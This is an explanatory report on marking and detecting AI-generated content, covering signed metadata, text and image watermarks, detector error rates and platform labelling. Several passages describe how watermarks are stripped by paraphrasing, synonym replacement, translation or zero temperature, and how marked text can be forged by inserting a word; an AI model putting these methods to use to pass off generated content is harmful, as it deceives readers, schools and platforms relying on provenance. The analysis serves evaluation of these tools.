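| None | Not found | Origin unknown |
| None | Found | Probably involved AI, but the history is lost |
| Valid, declares AI | Found | The two signals agree |
| Valid, declares AI | Not found | AI-generated according to the signer; the mark may be damaged or was never added |
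| Valid, does not mention AI | Not found | Depends on how far one trusts the signer |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | Conflict that someone needs to investigate |

Nemecek and colleagues tested a joint check of this kind on 3,500 files, including compressed, cropped and screenshot-like versions, and it classified all of them correctly. The perfect score is limited evidence because the researchers controlled both the marking and the signing, used one very durable watermark and did not try to remove it. If an attacker had removed the watermark, the misleading record would have been the only signal left.

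They call a picture with conflicting signals an "authenticated fake". Every such picture in their experiment was fake, but elsewhere the record could be accurate and the watermark forged, or the detector could have raised a false alarm. A single combined score would hide this uncertainty. OpenAI's checking service avoids the problem by returning separate results for C2PA and SynthID, with no overall verdict. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Content provenance*, includes an example in which the service finds a trusted record but no watermark.

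Editing programs could prevent many conflicts by looking for an existing watermark before they sign a new record, and Nemecek and colleagues suggest that the C2PA standard could require this check. The program would then detect that the station picture came from a generator, even if someone had deleted the app's record first. Makers of editing software would need access to detectors for all the major generators, which is easier to arrange now that several companies share SynthID.

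## Watermarks in text

An encoder can slightly change many of a picture's millions of pixels without anyone noticing. Text has much less room for hidden changes because readers see every letter. C2PA can hide a signed record among the characters, but that record rarely survives ordinary copying and editing. The text watermarks that AI companies now use rely instead on the randomness in many of a language model's word choices, and they add no characters.

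### How a model picks the next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Raschka's illustrated lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives two examples. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model gives "Berlin" almost all the probability. After "The weather today is cold and", "gray" and "overcast" may be about equally likely, and neither is a worse choice. The software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is one reason a chatbot can answer the same question in different words.

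Normally, the random number used to pick each token comes from an ordinary generator and is not kept. Watermarking software instead computes the number from a secret key and the last few tokens. The text looks just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers later and check whether the words fit them. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral's paper on its own watermark, compares this to coin flips that come from a secret formula. Someone who knows the formula can predict every flip, while an ordinary coin would match 12 predictions in a row only about once in 4,096 attempts.

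The key affects only the draw, so a developer can add a watermark to an existing model without retraining it.

### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known early method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before drawing each token, the software uses the previous token and a key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then raises the scores of the green tokens. If the green tokens have a quarter of the total probability and the software doubles their weight, the chance of drawing one rises from 25% to 40%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4.

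The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from γT, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

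In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the passage has 80 green tokens, z = 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Under a normal distribution, unmarked text would score this high about 5 times in ten million. The normal distribution understates the probability of such rare results, and an exact count gives about 2 in a million. Either figure is strong evidence of a watermark.

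A shorter passage gives much weaker evidence. If 20 of 50 tokens are green, the share is still 40%, but z is only 2.4, and about one in 70 unmarked passages of that length would score at least as high.

The main drawback of the green list is that it changes the model's word probabilities. A larger boost makes the watermark easier to detect, but also makes the model more likely to produce a green word that fits the sentence less well.

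### Keyed randomness and tournaments

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method in 2022 that avoids this bias. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that candidate.

| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
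|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| damp | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.03 |

"Overcast" wins here, although "grey" was twice as likely. In another sentence the keyed numbers, r, would be different, and over many sentences each word wins at exactly the rate set by the model's probabilities. But the winners tend to have high values of r, which the detector measures by adding up −ln(1 − r) over the passage. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while "overcast" contributes 1.6.

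Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses tokens through a knockout tournament. For a tournament of four, the software draws four candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token can come up more than once. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a 0 or a 1 for the first round and a separate 0 or 1 for the second. The higher value wins each match, and a coin flip settles ties.

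| Match | Keyed values | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First round: grey v overcast | 1 v 0 | grey |
| First round: grey v damp | 1 v 1 | damp, on a coin flip |
| Final: grey v damp | 0 v 1 | damp |

The model writes "damp". A detector with the key later finds that "damp" had a 1 in both rounds. Words in unmarked text have a 1 about half the time, but words that won a tournament have one more often, and the excess adds up over a long passage. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still has its usual chance of being written, because a key is as likely to favour "overcast" as "damp".

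More tournament rounds give a stronger watermark signal. Actually running 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, so software calculates each word's chance of winning directly from the model's probabilities.

### Text with few choices

A watermark can act only where the model has a real choice. The four-candidate tournament shows how quickly the signal disappears when it doesn't. In a first-round match between two different words, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it loses that chance only if both words have a 0. In a match between two copies of the same word, the winner has a 1 only half the time. The average value for a first-round winner is therefore

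½ + ¼ × (the chance that the two candidates differ)

If two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time, and the average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the candidates differ only about 2% of the time, and the average is 0.505, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. Statistical evidence grows with the square root of a passage's length, so the second kind of text must be more than 600 times as long to give the same evidence.

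Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's method as a version of SynthID-Text. It gives the example of a sentence on Isaac Newton's *Principia* where only "Mathematica" can come next, which leaves no room for a watermark. Sums such as "2 + 2 =" also have only one correct continuation. Most program code has to be exact too, so a watermark has more room in the comments written for other programmers than in the instructions the computer runs. If a user asks Claude only to correct an essay's grammar, the mark can exist only in the words Claude changes, which may be too few for it to be detected.

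Code can also cause false alarms because it is often repetitive, and the z test treats every token as separate evidence. Suppose a programmer's own ten-token line happens to contain six green tokens, which occurs about once in 50 such lines. If the line appears 20 times in a file, the detector counts 120 green tokens out of 200 and calculates a z of 11.4, although all 20 copies reflect a single coincidence. A detector can avoid this error by counting each repeated phrase only once.

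Users can also remove the random choice that the watermark relies on. Companies that build on a language model can often adjust its "temperature", which controls how strongly random selection favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the key cannot affect the choice.

### The Gemini experiment

Google's main evidence that SynthID-Text does not make answers worse comes from a live test reported in the *Nature* paper. Google watermarked responses for part of its Gemini traffic and left the rest unwatermarked, then compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, human raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

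A test this large would probably have revealed a drop in quality that ordinary users cared about, but it is weaker evidence about subtler effects. Most people never rate an answer, and those who do are judging whether it helped them rather than small differences in word choice. Ratings of single answers also cannot show whether a model has begun to give everyone the same answer.

Anthropic saw no effect from watermarking on content, creativity or readability in its own tests. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) does not accept this kind of evidence and rejects giving up any clarity or meaning for a hidden mark.

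### Keeping some of the randomness

Loss of variety is a weakness of Aaronson's method. The key and the preceding tokens determine each new token, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer both times.

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, limits how much of the randomness the key can use up. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, explains the idea with a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and either word can come up with any particular key. Entropy is the standard measure of randomness. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so this watermark uses about 12% of the available randomness,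 while Aaronson's uses all of it.

A weaker pull on each word is harder to find once someone has edited the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove this for very long texts. They describe a text of n tokens with two quantities:

- The share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing is about n^(−p).
- The model's freedom of choice, meaning the probability left over after the likeliest token, is about n^(−q).

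Detection with the basic form of textGrain is possible if p + q < ½ and impossible if p + q > ½. For Aaronson's method the condition is 2p + q < 1, which allows heavier editing whenever q is above zero. If q is 0.4, for example, p must be below 0.1 for textGrain and below 0.3 for Aaronson's method. In a text of 10,000 tokens, those limits correspond to about 40% of the tokens keeping the mark for textGrain and about 6% for Aaronson's method. The proof ignores constant factors, so these percentages illustrate how the two methods rank but do not predict results for a real document.

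Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy watermark that uses as little randomness as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not. The weakness therefore comes from how textGrain builds its signal, and a later design might keep the variety without the same loss of detectability.

Mistral's Keyrings method is a form of Aaronson's, but the company holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request, so the same question can receive different answers. The detector has to try every set, and each extra set adds another chance of a false match. In Mistral's tests on 256-token passages, the method detected 91% to 95% of marked responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. textGrain and SynthID-Text detected fewer when Mistral tuned them to lose a comparable amount of variety.

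Rijo (2026), however, reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text. Both companies ran their own tests and chose what to measure, so neither result settles which method is best. An outside laboratory could settle it by testing all the methods on the same model and texts.

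### What editing does to the mark

OpenAI's tests of a watermark in a commercial product found that longer passages were easier to detect. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages that were 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those that were 400 tokens long. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose its words.

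The company also found that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. A student could therefore usually escape detection this way without any technical knowledge.

The green-list example, where 200 tokens gave a z of 4.9, helps explain the steep fall. Replacing a word destroys the evidence from that word and gives the detector the wrong context for the words after it. Each replacement spoils two tokens if the green list depends on one previous token, and can spoil five if it depends on the previous four, as Raschka says Claude's choices do. The table shows the average z that would remain if someone replaced words at random.

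| Words replaced | List depends on one previous token | List depends on four previous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A detector with a 1% false positive rate requires a z-score of about 2.3, so on average it still detects the watermark after the heavier editing in the middle column, but not in the last column. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of Claude or ChatGPT, whose watermarks do not use green lists.

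Paraphrasing by another AI model does far more damage, since it can change nearly every word at once. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that even a small model running on someone's own computer can do this well enough, and that no law will put a watermark in every such model. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which rules out watermarks that no attacker can remove, covers text as well as pictures, and text is the easier target because tools for rewriting it are so common. Software for the purpose appeared at once. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes a free removal tool that thousands of programmers bookmarked within a day. (The same article describes Claude's watermark as a green list, which contradicts Anthropic's own account.)

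Translation can remove a watermark or add one, depending on which system does it. If someone runs Claude's English answer through another company's translator, that translator generates all the new words, so Claude's watermark is likely to disappear. If someone asks Claude to translate an essay they wrote themselves, Claude generates every word of the translation, so the result carries a full watermark even though the ideas are entirely human. Anthropic warns of both effects but gives no error rates for either.

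Li told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged. This use is limited, but it covers a great deal of text, including much of what automated accounts and careless users post.

### Forgery and the Commission's study

A watermark that survives small edits also survives those that reverse the text's meaning. Someone who doesn't know the key or understand the method could ask a company's chatbot for a paragraph of sound medical advice, insert the word "not" in the right place and publish it as the company's work. The detector would still find the watermark because the change affects the evidence from a handful of tokens at most.

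A more ambitious forger could try to learn the pattern and write new text that carries it. This is easier if the pattern depends on only one previous token, because the same green list returns every time that token appears, and anyone who collects enough output can work out which words are on it. A pattern that depends on several tokens is harder to learn because it repeats less often, but it is also easier to destroy, as the table above shows, so developers have to choose between the two risks.

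Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, found the same conflict across the whole field. This study, which the European Commission ordered from an independent expert, compares five families of method, including watermarks, metadata, logging and forensic detection. Puccetti assesses them against five requirements drawn from the AI Act:

- **Effectiveness:** how well the method separates AI text from human text.
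- **Robustness:** how well it withstands editing.
- **Reliability:** how consistently it works on different kinds of text, and how hard it is to forge.
- **Accessibility:** how easily people can run a check and understand the answer.
- **Interoperability:** whether one detector could cover every company's output.

No family of methods meets all five requirements. Methods that withstand editing can be forged, while those that resist forgery are easy to remove. Signed metadata, for example, is hard to forge but disappears when someone pastes the text into a new document. All the families can meet the accessibility requirement, but none can meet the interoperability requirement unless the companies agree on a common approach with one another and with the authorities.

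Adding signed metadata to a watermark gives only limited protection against forgery. The metadata would reveal the inserted "not", because the file would no longer match its signed hash. But a forger can delete the metadata before editing the text, leaving only the watermark, which still points to the company.

Puccetti therefore recommends different combinations for different uses. A general chatbot could use both metadata and a watermark, and possibly add logging and forensic detection. A customer-service assistant built for one product could rely mainly on a watermark, since its answers usually appear as plain text on a screen. Puccetti suggests metadata for sensitive documents, such as AI-generated medical reports. This is sensible because a hospital keeps such reports as files and has more reason to worry about a forged report than about someone stripping the metadata from a real one.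 The study also concludes that the methods take few resources to run compared with generating the text and do not significantly lower its quality.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Aaronson developed his method at OpenAI. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's text watermarking tool had been ready for about a year while staff argued over whether to launch it. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

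OpenAI then confirmed that the tool existed and gave other reasons for not releasing it. The watermark withstood local changes, but people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting it. The company also worried that a mark would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

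The fact that determined people can remove a watermark cannot fully explain the delay, because it is true of every version, including the one OpenAI eventually shipped. The survey illustrates the competition problem that supporters of a common legal duty describe. Google's decision is evidence against their view. It has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, two years before the EU required it.

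### Claude from August 2026

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) soon pointed out that a press officer who writes a release and uses Claude only to tidy or translate it could end up publishing a document with an AI signature.

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because it says it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The watermark is part of how Claude generates text, so it is present in Anthropic's apps, its coding tools and products that other companies build on Claude. It contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

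Anthropic's promise to mark text at first covered only models launched in the EU from 2 August. By early December, the list in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings. This could matter because the developers who change these settings are mostly companies building their own products, and their customers may not know which model or settings produced a text.

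According to Anthropic, a positive result indicates that Claude probably processed the text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A negative result is even less informative, because the passage may be too short, someone may have rewritten it, or it may come from another company's model, which uses a different key. Neither result changes who owns the text or who is legally responsible for it.

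Readers cannot see the watermark in Claude's text, and few people can test for it. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some companies that have to verify marks on their own output. By contrast, anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with a free public tool.

### What the others had shipped by December

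Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. On 5 October, OpenAI said that text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, would carry textGrain watermarks for eligible users in the EU within the following weeks, which suggested it would finish before the deadline. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark for some of those models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI is also working with cloud companies that resell its models, and plans to publish the code.

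An American student's essay therefore carries a mark if Claude wrote it, but generally not if ChatGPT did. OpenAI describes its regional launch as a way to learn from real use, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI's own error rates support that caution. But text crosses borders easily, so European readers will still see plenty of unmarked text that ChatGPT generated in the United States. A regional default also gives OpenAI less experience with the mark than a global one would.

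樊 reports that OpenAI's tests of its model Astra showed no meaningful loss of performance with the watermark on. Li cautions that the settings OpenAI tuned for English may not suit Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and different patterns of word choice and would need its own tuning. Error rates measured in one language may not hold in another.

Mistral published its description of Keyrings on the day of the deadline. The description includes computer-checked proofs of the method's guarantees, one of which is that each draw follows the model's own probabilities. The proofs cover the mathematics of the draw, but not how well a watermark survives determined editing.

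### Why the detectors stay closed

OpenAI also restricts its text detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, although its tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone. The company cites the risk of missed marks and false positives. Li gives another reason: someone with unlimited access could keep changing a few words in a text and resubmitting it until the detector found nothing.

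The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a person who wants to remove a mark can have another model paraphrase the whole text and be fairly confident the mark is gone without using a detector. Restricting access to the detector mostly stops people who want to remove the mark with as few changes as possible, and it also prevents honest readers from checking text for a mark.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes a compromise with two keys. Some tokens follow a key that a public detector can test, and the rest follow a key that the company keeps private. Someone who edits a text until the public detector no longer finds the watermark will weaken the public part more than the private part, and the company can detect the imbalance. The paper accepts that many users would misunderstand the results but still argues for a public tool, because AI agents now produce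 a great deal of text that people share unaltered, and watermarks work best in such text.

OpenAI's worry about false positives is more persuasive, because many people who run a public check would treat the result as proof. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives, but the check would also miss more watermarked passages that are short or edited.

Even if companies opened their detectors, readers would still need a separate tool for each company. Puccetti suggests a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would look for signed metadata in a text and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating company's detector. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, EU obligations to make watermark detection interoperable apply from 2 February 2027. But each extra detector would add false positives. If ten independent detectors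 each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, about 9.6% of those texts would set off at least one detector, so each detector in a shared service would need a false positive rate well below the 1% at which OpenAI reported its results.

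## Detectors, platforms and labels after publication

The app may attach both a signed record and a watermark to the picture of the flooded station. These inform a viewer only if at least one survives the upload, someone with the right detector looks for it, the platform acts on the result, and the viewer understands the notice. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of marked pictures would reach viewers with a notice they understood.

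### What survives an upload

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested what four large platforms do to files marked as AI-generated. In September they made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools, posted them, and downloaded the posts wherever a platform allowed it. Most of the original marks were missing from the downloads. Those that survived were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find, presumably because those companies put watermarks in the content itself.

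The table combines these findings with an analysis from March by IPTC (2026). "Ordinary metadata" here means an unsigned field that declares AI use.

| Platform | What it reads | What happens to the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Ordinary metadata but apparently not C2PA in March; labelled several C2PA-signed files in September | Most disappear (September) |
| LinkedIn | C2PA but not ordinary metadata (March) | Shows an icon but strips the record, according to IPTC's guide |
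| Pinterest | Both, but missed Google's more complex C2PA records (March) | Not tested |
| TikTok | C2PA and signals from its own tools (August) | Most disappear, but TikTok adds a signed record of its own label (September) |
| X | Does not disclose its methods (August) | Most disappear (September) |
| YouTube | C2PA, signals from its own tools and an internal detection system (August) | Some downloaded files contained C2PA data (September) |

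To protect privacy, a platform could delete a photograph's location but keep the declaration that AI made it, although it would have to sign the new copy. TikTok's practice shows that this is feasible, because if someone downloads a labelled post and uploads it elsewhere, the next platform can still read the declaration.

Signed records are also rare on news websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives counts from Metawatch, a project that collects images from news sites and checks their metadata. By 1 July 2026 it had examined 6,845 images and found 15 with a C2PA record, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% on 19 May. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site, and without them the share is 0.16%. OpenAI had signed six, more than anyone else, and IPTC, Adobe and Canva had signed the rest, so none came from a camera maker.

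Thirteen of the 15 records were valid. Of the other two, one belonged to a picture that had changed since signing, which typically happens when a website compresses its images, and one had an expired certificate. The count cannot show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a record that a newsroom's software removed. But on these figures, a reader who distrusted every image without a record would distrust 998 of every 1,000 news images.

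### Finding the right detector

A surviving watermark is useful only to someone who can test for it, and each company's detector mainly covers its own products. The table draws partly on a comparison by EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union.

| Company | Anyone can check | Only approved users can check | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio and video, by asking Gemini | A separate dashboard for journalists and early testers | Missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image |
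| OpenAI | Images and audio, on a web page | Text | No video, so journalists try screenshots from a clip |
| Anthropic | Signed metadata in files | Text | The public cannot test a passage for a watermark |

None of these tools can prove that a suspicious file was not made by AI. When OpenAI's tool finds no signal, for example, the result is inconclusive. A positive result is more informative, but an outsider cannot always confirm it. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that only the provider holding the secret key can test for its text watermark. A writer who disputes the result therefore has to rely on the company that ran the test.

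Many generators still had no public detector in August 2026, when new rules in California and the EU began to require one. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS to examine 13 companies. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

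Ordinary editing causes some detection failures. According to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*, Reuters made 40 images with Meta's new generator, and Meta's detector recognised every original. After Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 22. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

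### Sharing detection between companies

Several companies already use SynthID, so one checker could in principle cover them all. EBU Spotlight describes Google's detector as limited to Google's own AI, but Rijsbosch and colleagues, who used Gemini to look for SynthID, also list the watermark for files from OpenAI and Runway. But a method for removing SynthID would work on all these companies' files, and the other companies would depend on Google to fix the weakness.

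The central verifier that Puccetti suggested for text could also check images and audio, and each company could keep its own watermark without revealing its secret key. OpenAI already lets outside developers send files to its image and audio checks automatically, which is one of the parts such a verifier would need. But a central service could expose a journalist's leaked photograph to a dozen companies unless the detectors ran on the verifier's own computers.

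Platforms could also run the detectors themselves, which the EU's code encourages. The platform would check each upload, so viewers would not have to find a tool or even suspect that a picture is AI-generated. In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl notes that China goes further by giving platforms their own marking and labelling duties.

Like Xiang Li, Friedl worries that public access makes a detector easier to evade. Friedl also criticises the EU's code for making public access the default for images, audio and video, where determined deceivers have the most to gain. Checks inside platforms would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because a deceiver could post test versions from a spare account until one went unlabelled. Public access still seems the better default for images because, as with text, restrictions hinder honest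 users more than skilled attackers.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a school district checks 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. The detector finds 90% of the marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alarms: 9,000 × 0.01 = 90

Of the 990 flags, 90 are wrong, or about one in eleven. If only 100 of the 10,000 were marked, the same detector would produce 90 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so more than half its flags would be wrong.

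Forensic detectors, which need no mark, can also flag human writing as AI or miss AI writing. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three such detectors on passages of about 500 words. Of 495 human passages, written by 99 well-known authors before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. When the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate, they missed between 10% and 18%.

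The next table applies some current error rates to 10,000 items, 1,000 of them AI-generated. The first row repeats the watermark example, where the 1,000 items are watermarked texts.

| Detector | Share found | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark example | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| Pangram, imitated style | 90% | 0% in the test | 900 | 0 | 0% |
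| Originality.ai, imitated style | 82% | 4% | 820 | 360 | 31% |
| Video detectors, best average in a crisis-video test | 7.5% | 5% | 75 | 450 | 86% |

Pangram's true false positive rate may be above zero, even though it flagged none of the 495 human passages. Even if the passages were fully independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 54 of the 9,000 human texts, and about 6% of its flags would be wrong. That is still better than the watermark example, so forensic detection of long English texts now deserves a better reputation than it has.

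However, these results may not apply to other writers. A well-designed watermark gives false alarms mostly by chance, whereas a forensic detector is more likely to flag someone whose style resembles a model's. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction but only 1% of the blog posts and scientific writing. The writers Epoch AI sampled were established professionals, who may write quite differently from schoolchildren or people working in a second language. Epoch AI also did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing, both of which could cause detectors to miss more AI-generated text.

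### Forensic detection of video

Detectors for unmarked video are much weaker. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fake crisis footage from nine generators. Researchers often score a detector by how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing scores 50%. On this measure, the seven detectors averaged 44% to 57%, depending on the generator.

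At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors found on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fake videos. Flagging one video in 20 at random would find 5%. The best detector also changed from one generator to another, so a newsroom could not rely on whichever did best in an earlier test.

A low false positive rate can be uninformative if a detector rarely flags anything. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a November test of 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, included partly synthetic clips and footage that had passed through several platforms. Most of the detectors built on vision-language models, which analyse images and can produce written explanations of their decisions, defaulted to "real" and missed most of the fakes. A fluent explanation of why a video looks authentic could mislead an editor more than a score alone.

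Commercial detectors also have this difficulty. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. Nvidia introduced a video detector for broadcasters and news agencies in summer 2026, and EBU Spotlight reported mixed results with the demonstration version.

Friedl argues that the EU's code should have placed greater demands on AI developers for forensic detection, because forensic tools may be the only remedy when someone strips a mark or uses a generator that adds none. Large developers know the traces their models leave better than outsiders do. They could give detector makers samples from a new video generator before its release, which would address detectors' poor performance on unfamiliar generators. Marking should still come first while forensic video detection is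 this unreliable.

### What platforms label

Even when a platform could easily recognise a mark, it may not show viewers a label. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. Only 169 (33%) received a correct label. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it.

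For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. The table shows the share that each platform labelled, alongside the results of the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
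| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be chance, but the two tests used different generators, so the table cannot show exactly how much each platform improved. Across all four platforms in September, 36 of 59 uploads received a label.

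Many of the failures in March occurred because generators declared AI use in different ways and platforms did not recognise all of them. Meta's generator put the declaration in ordinary metadata, which Instagram sometimes recognised and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google put the same declaration inside C2PA records but used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both places. This would take little effort and would not require agreement among platforms, but they would still have to check for the declaration.

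Mismatched formats do not explain every missed label. Indicator found that results also varied with the device used for the upload. In September, TikTok did not label either OpenAI file, although both carried the C2PA metadata that TikTok lists among its detection methods. YouTube did not label a signed Grok video that the other three platforms labelled.

Labels are less common on the posts that matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Searches for subjects such as floods, war and elections found 43 deepfakes, defined as realistic synthetic or altered content that could pass for authentic. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label. Because there were so few posts, sampling error alone means the true share could be roughly 20% to 48%, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Across the whole sample, deepfakes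 with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The gap between 61% of test uploads and 33% of risky deepfakes is unsurprising, because the researchers left the marks in their files intact, while people spreading false war footage have good reason to remove them. In March, Meta's Oversight Board called on the company to invest in better detection tools (SiliconANGLE, *Meta told by Oversight Board better moderation is needed for AI-generated deepfakes*, 2026).

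In May, YouTube introduced an internal detection system to try to identify AI-generated content without relying on marks alone. Creators can remove labels that this system applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This distinction is appropriate given the difference in reliability, but the option that lets honest creators correct false alarms also lets deceptive ones remove accurate labels.

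A label can also be too inconspicuous to help. In the September study, viewers could see all the labels on TikTok and X directly, but only 82% of those on YouTube and 60% of those on Instagram. The rest were in the posts' descriptions, one or two clicks away.

### What viewers make of a label

An "AI-generated" label describes how someone made a picture, but viewers often treat it as a warning that the content may be false. Labels modestly reduce belief in fakes. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in a post's central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the same post without a label. An effect of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. The effect on people's stated willingness to share the post was smaller, at 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

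Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts, some labelled and some not. The posts included true claims and genuine photographs as well as false claims and AI images. For false claims with AI images, the chance of a correct judgement was 84.9% with a label and 82.1% without one. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with genuine photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

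An old flood photograph with a new caption correctly carries no AI label. The experiment suggests that labels elsewhere in the feed could make it more convincing. A platform could reduce this effect by explaining beside each label that it concerns the picture's origin and that unlabelled posts have not passed a fact check. Icons can also mislead. Young and colleagues point out that anyone can paste the Content Credentials symbol onto a picture that has no Content Credentials record.

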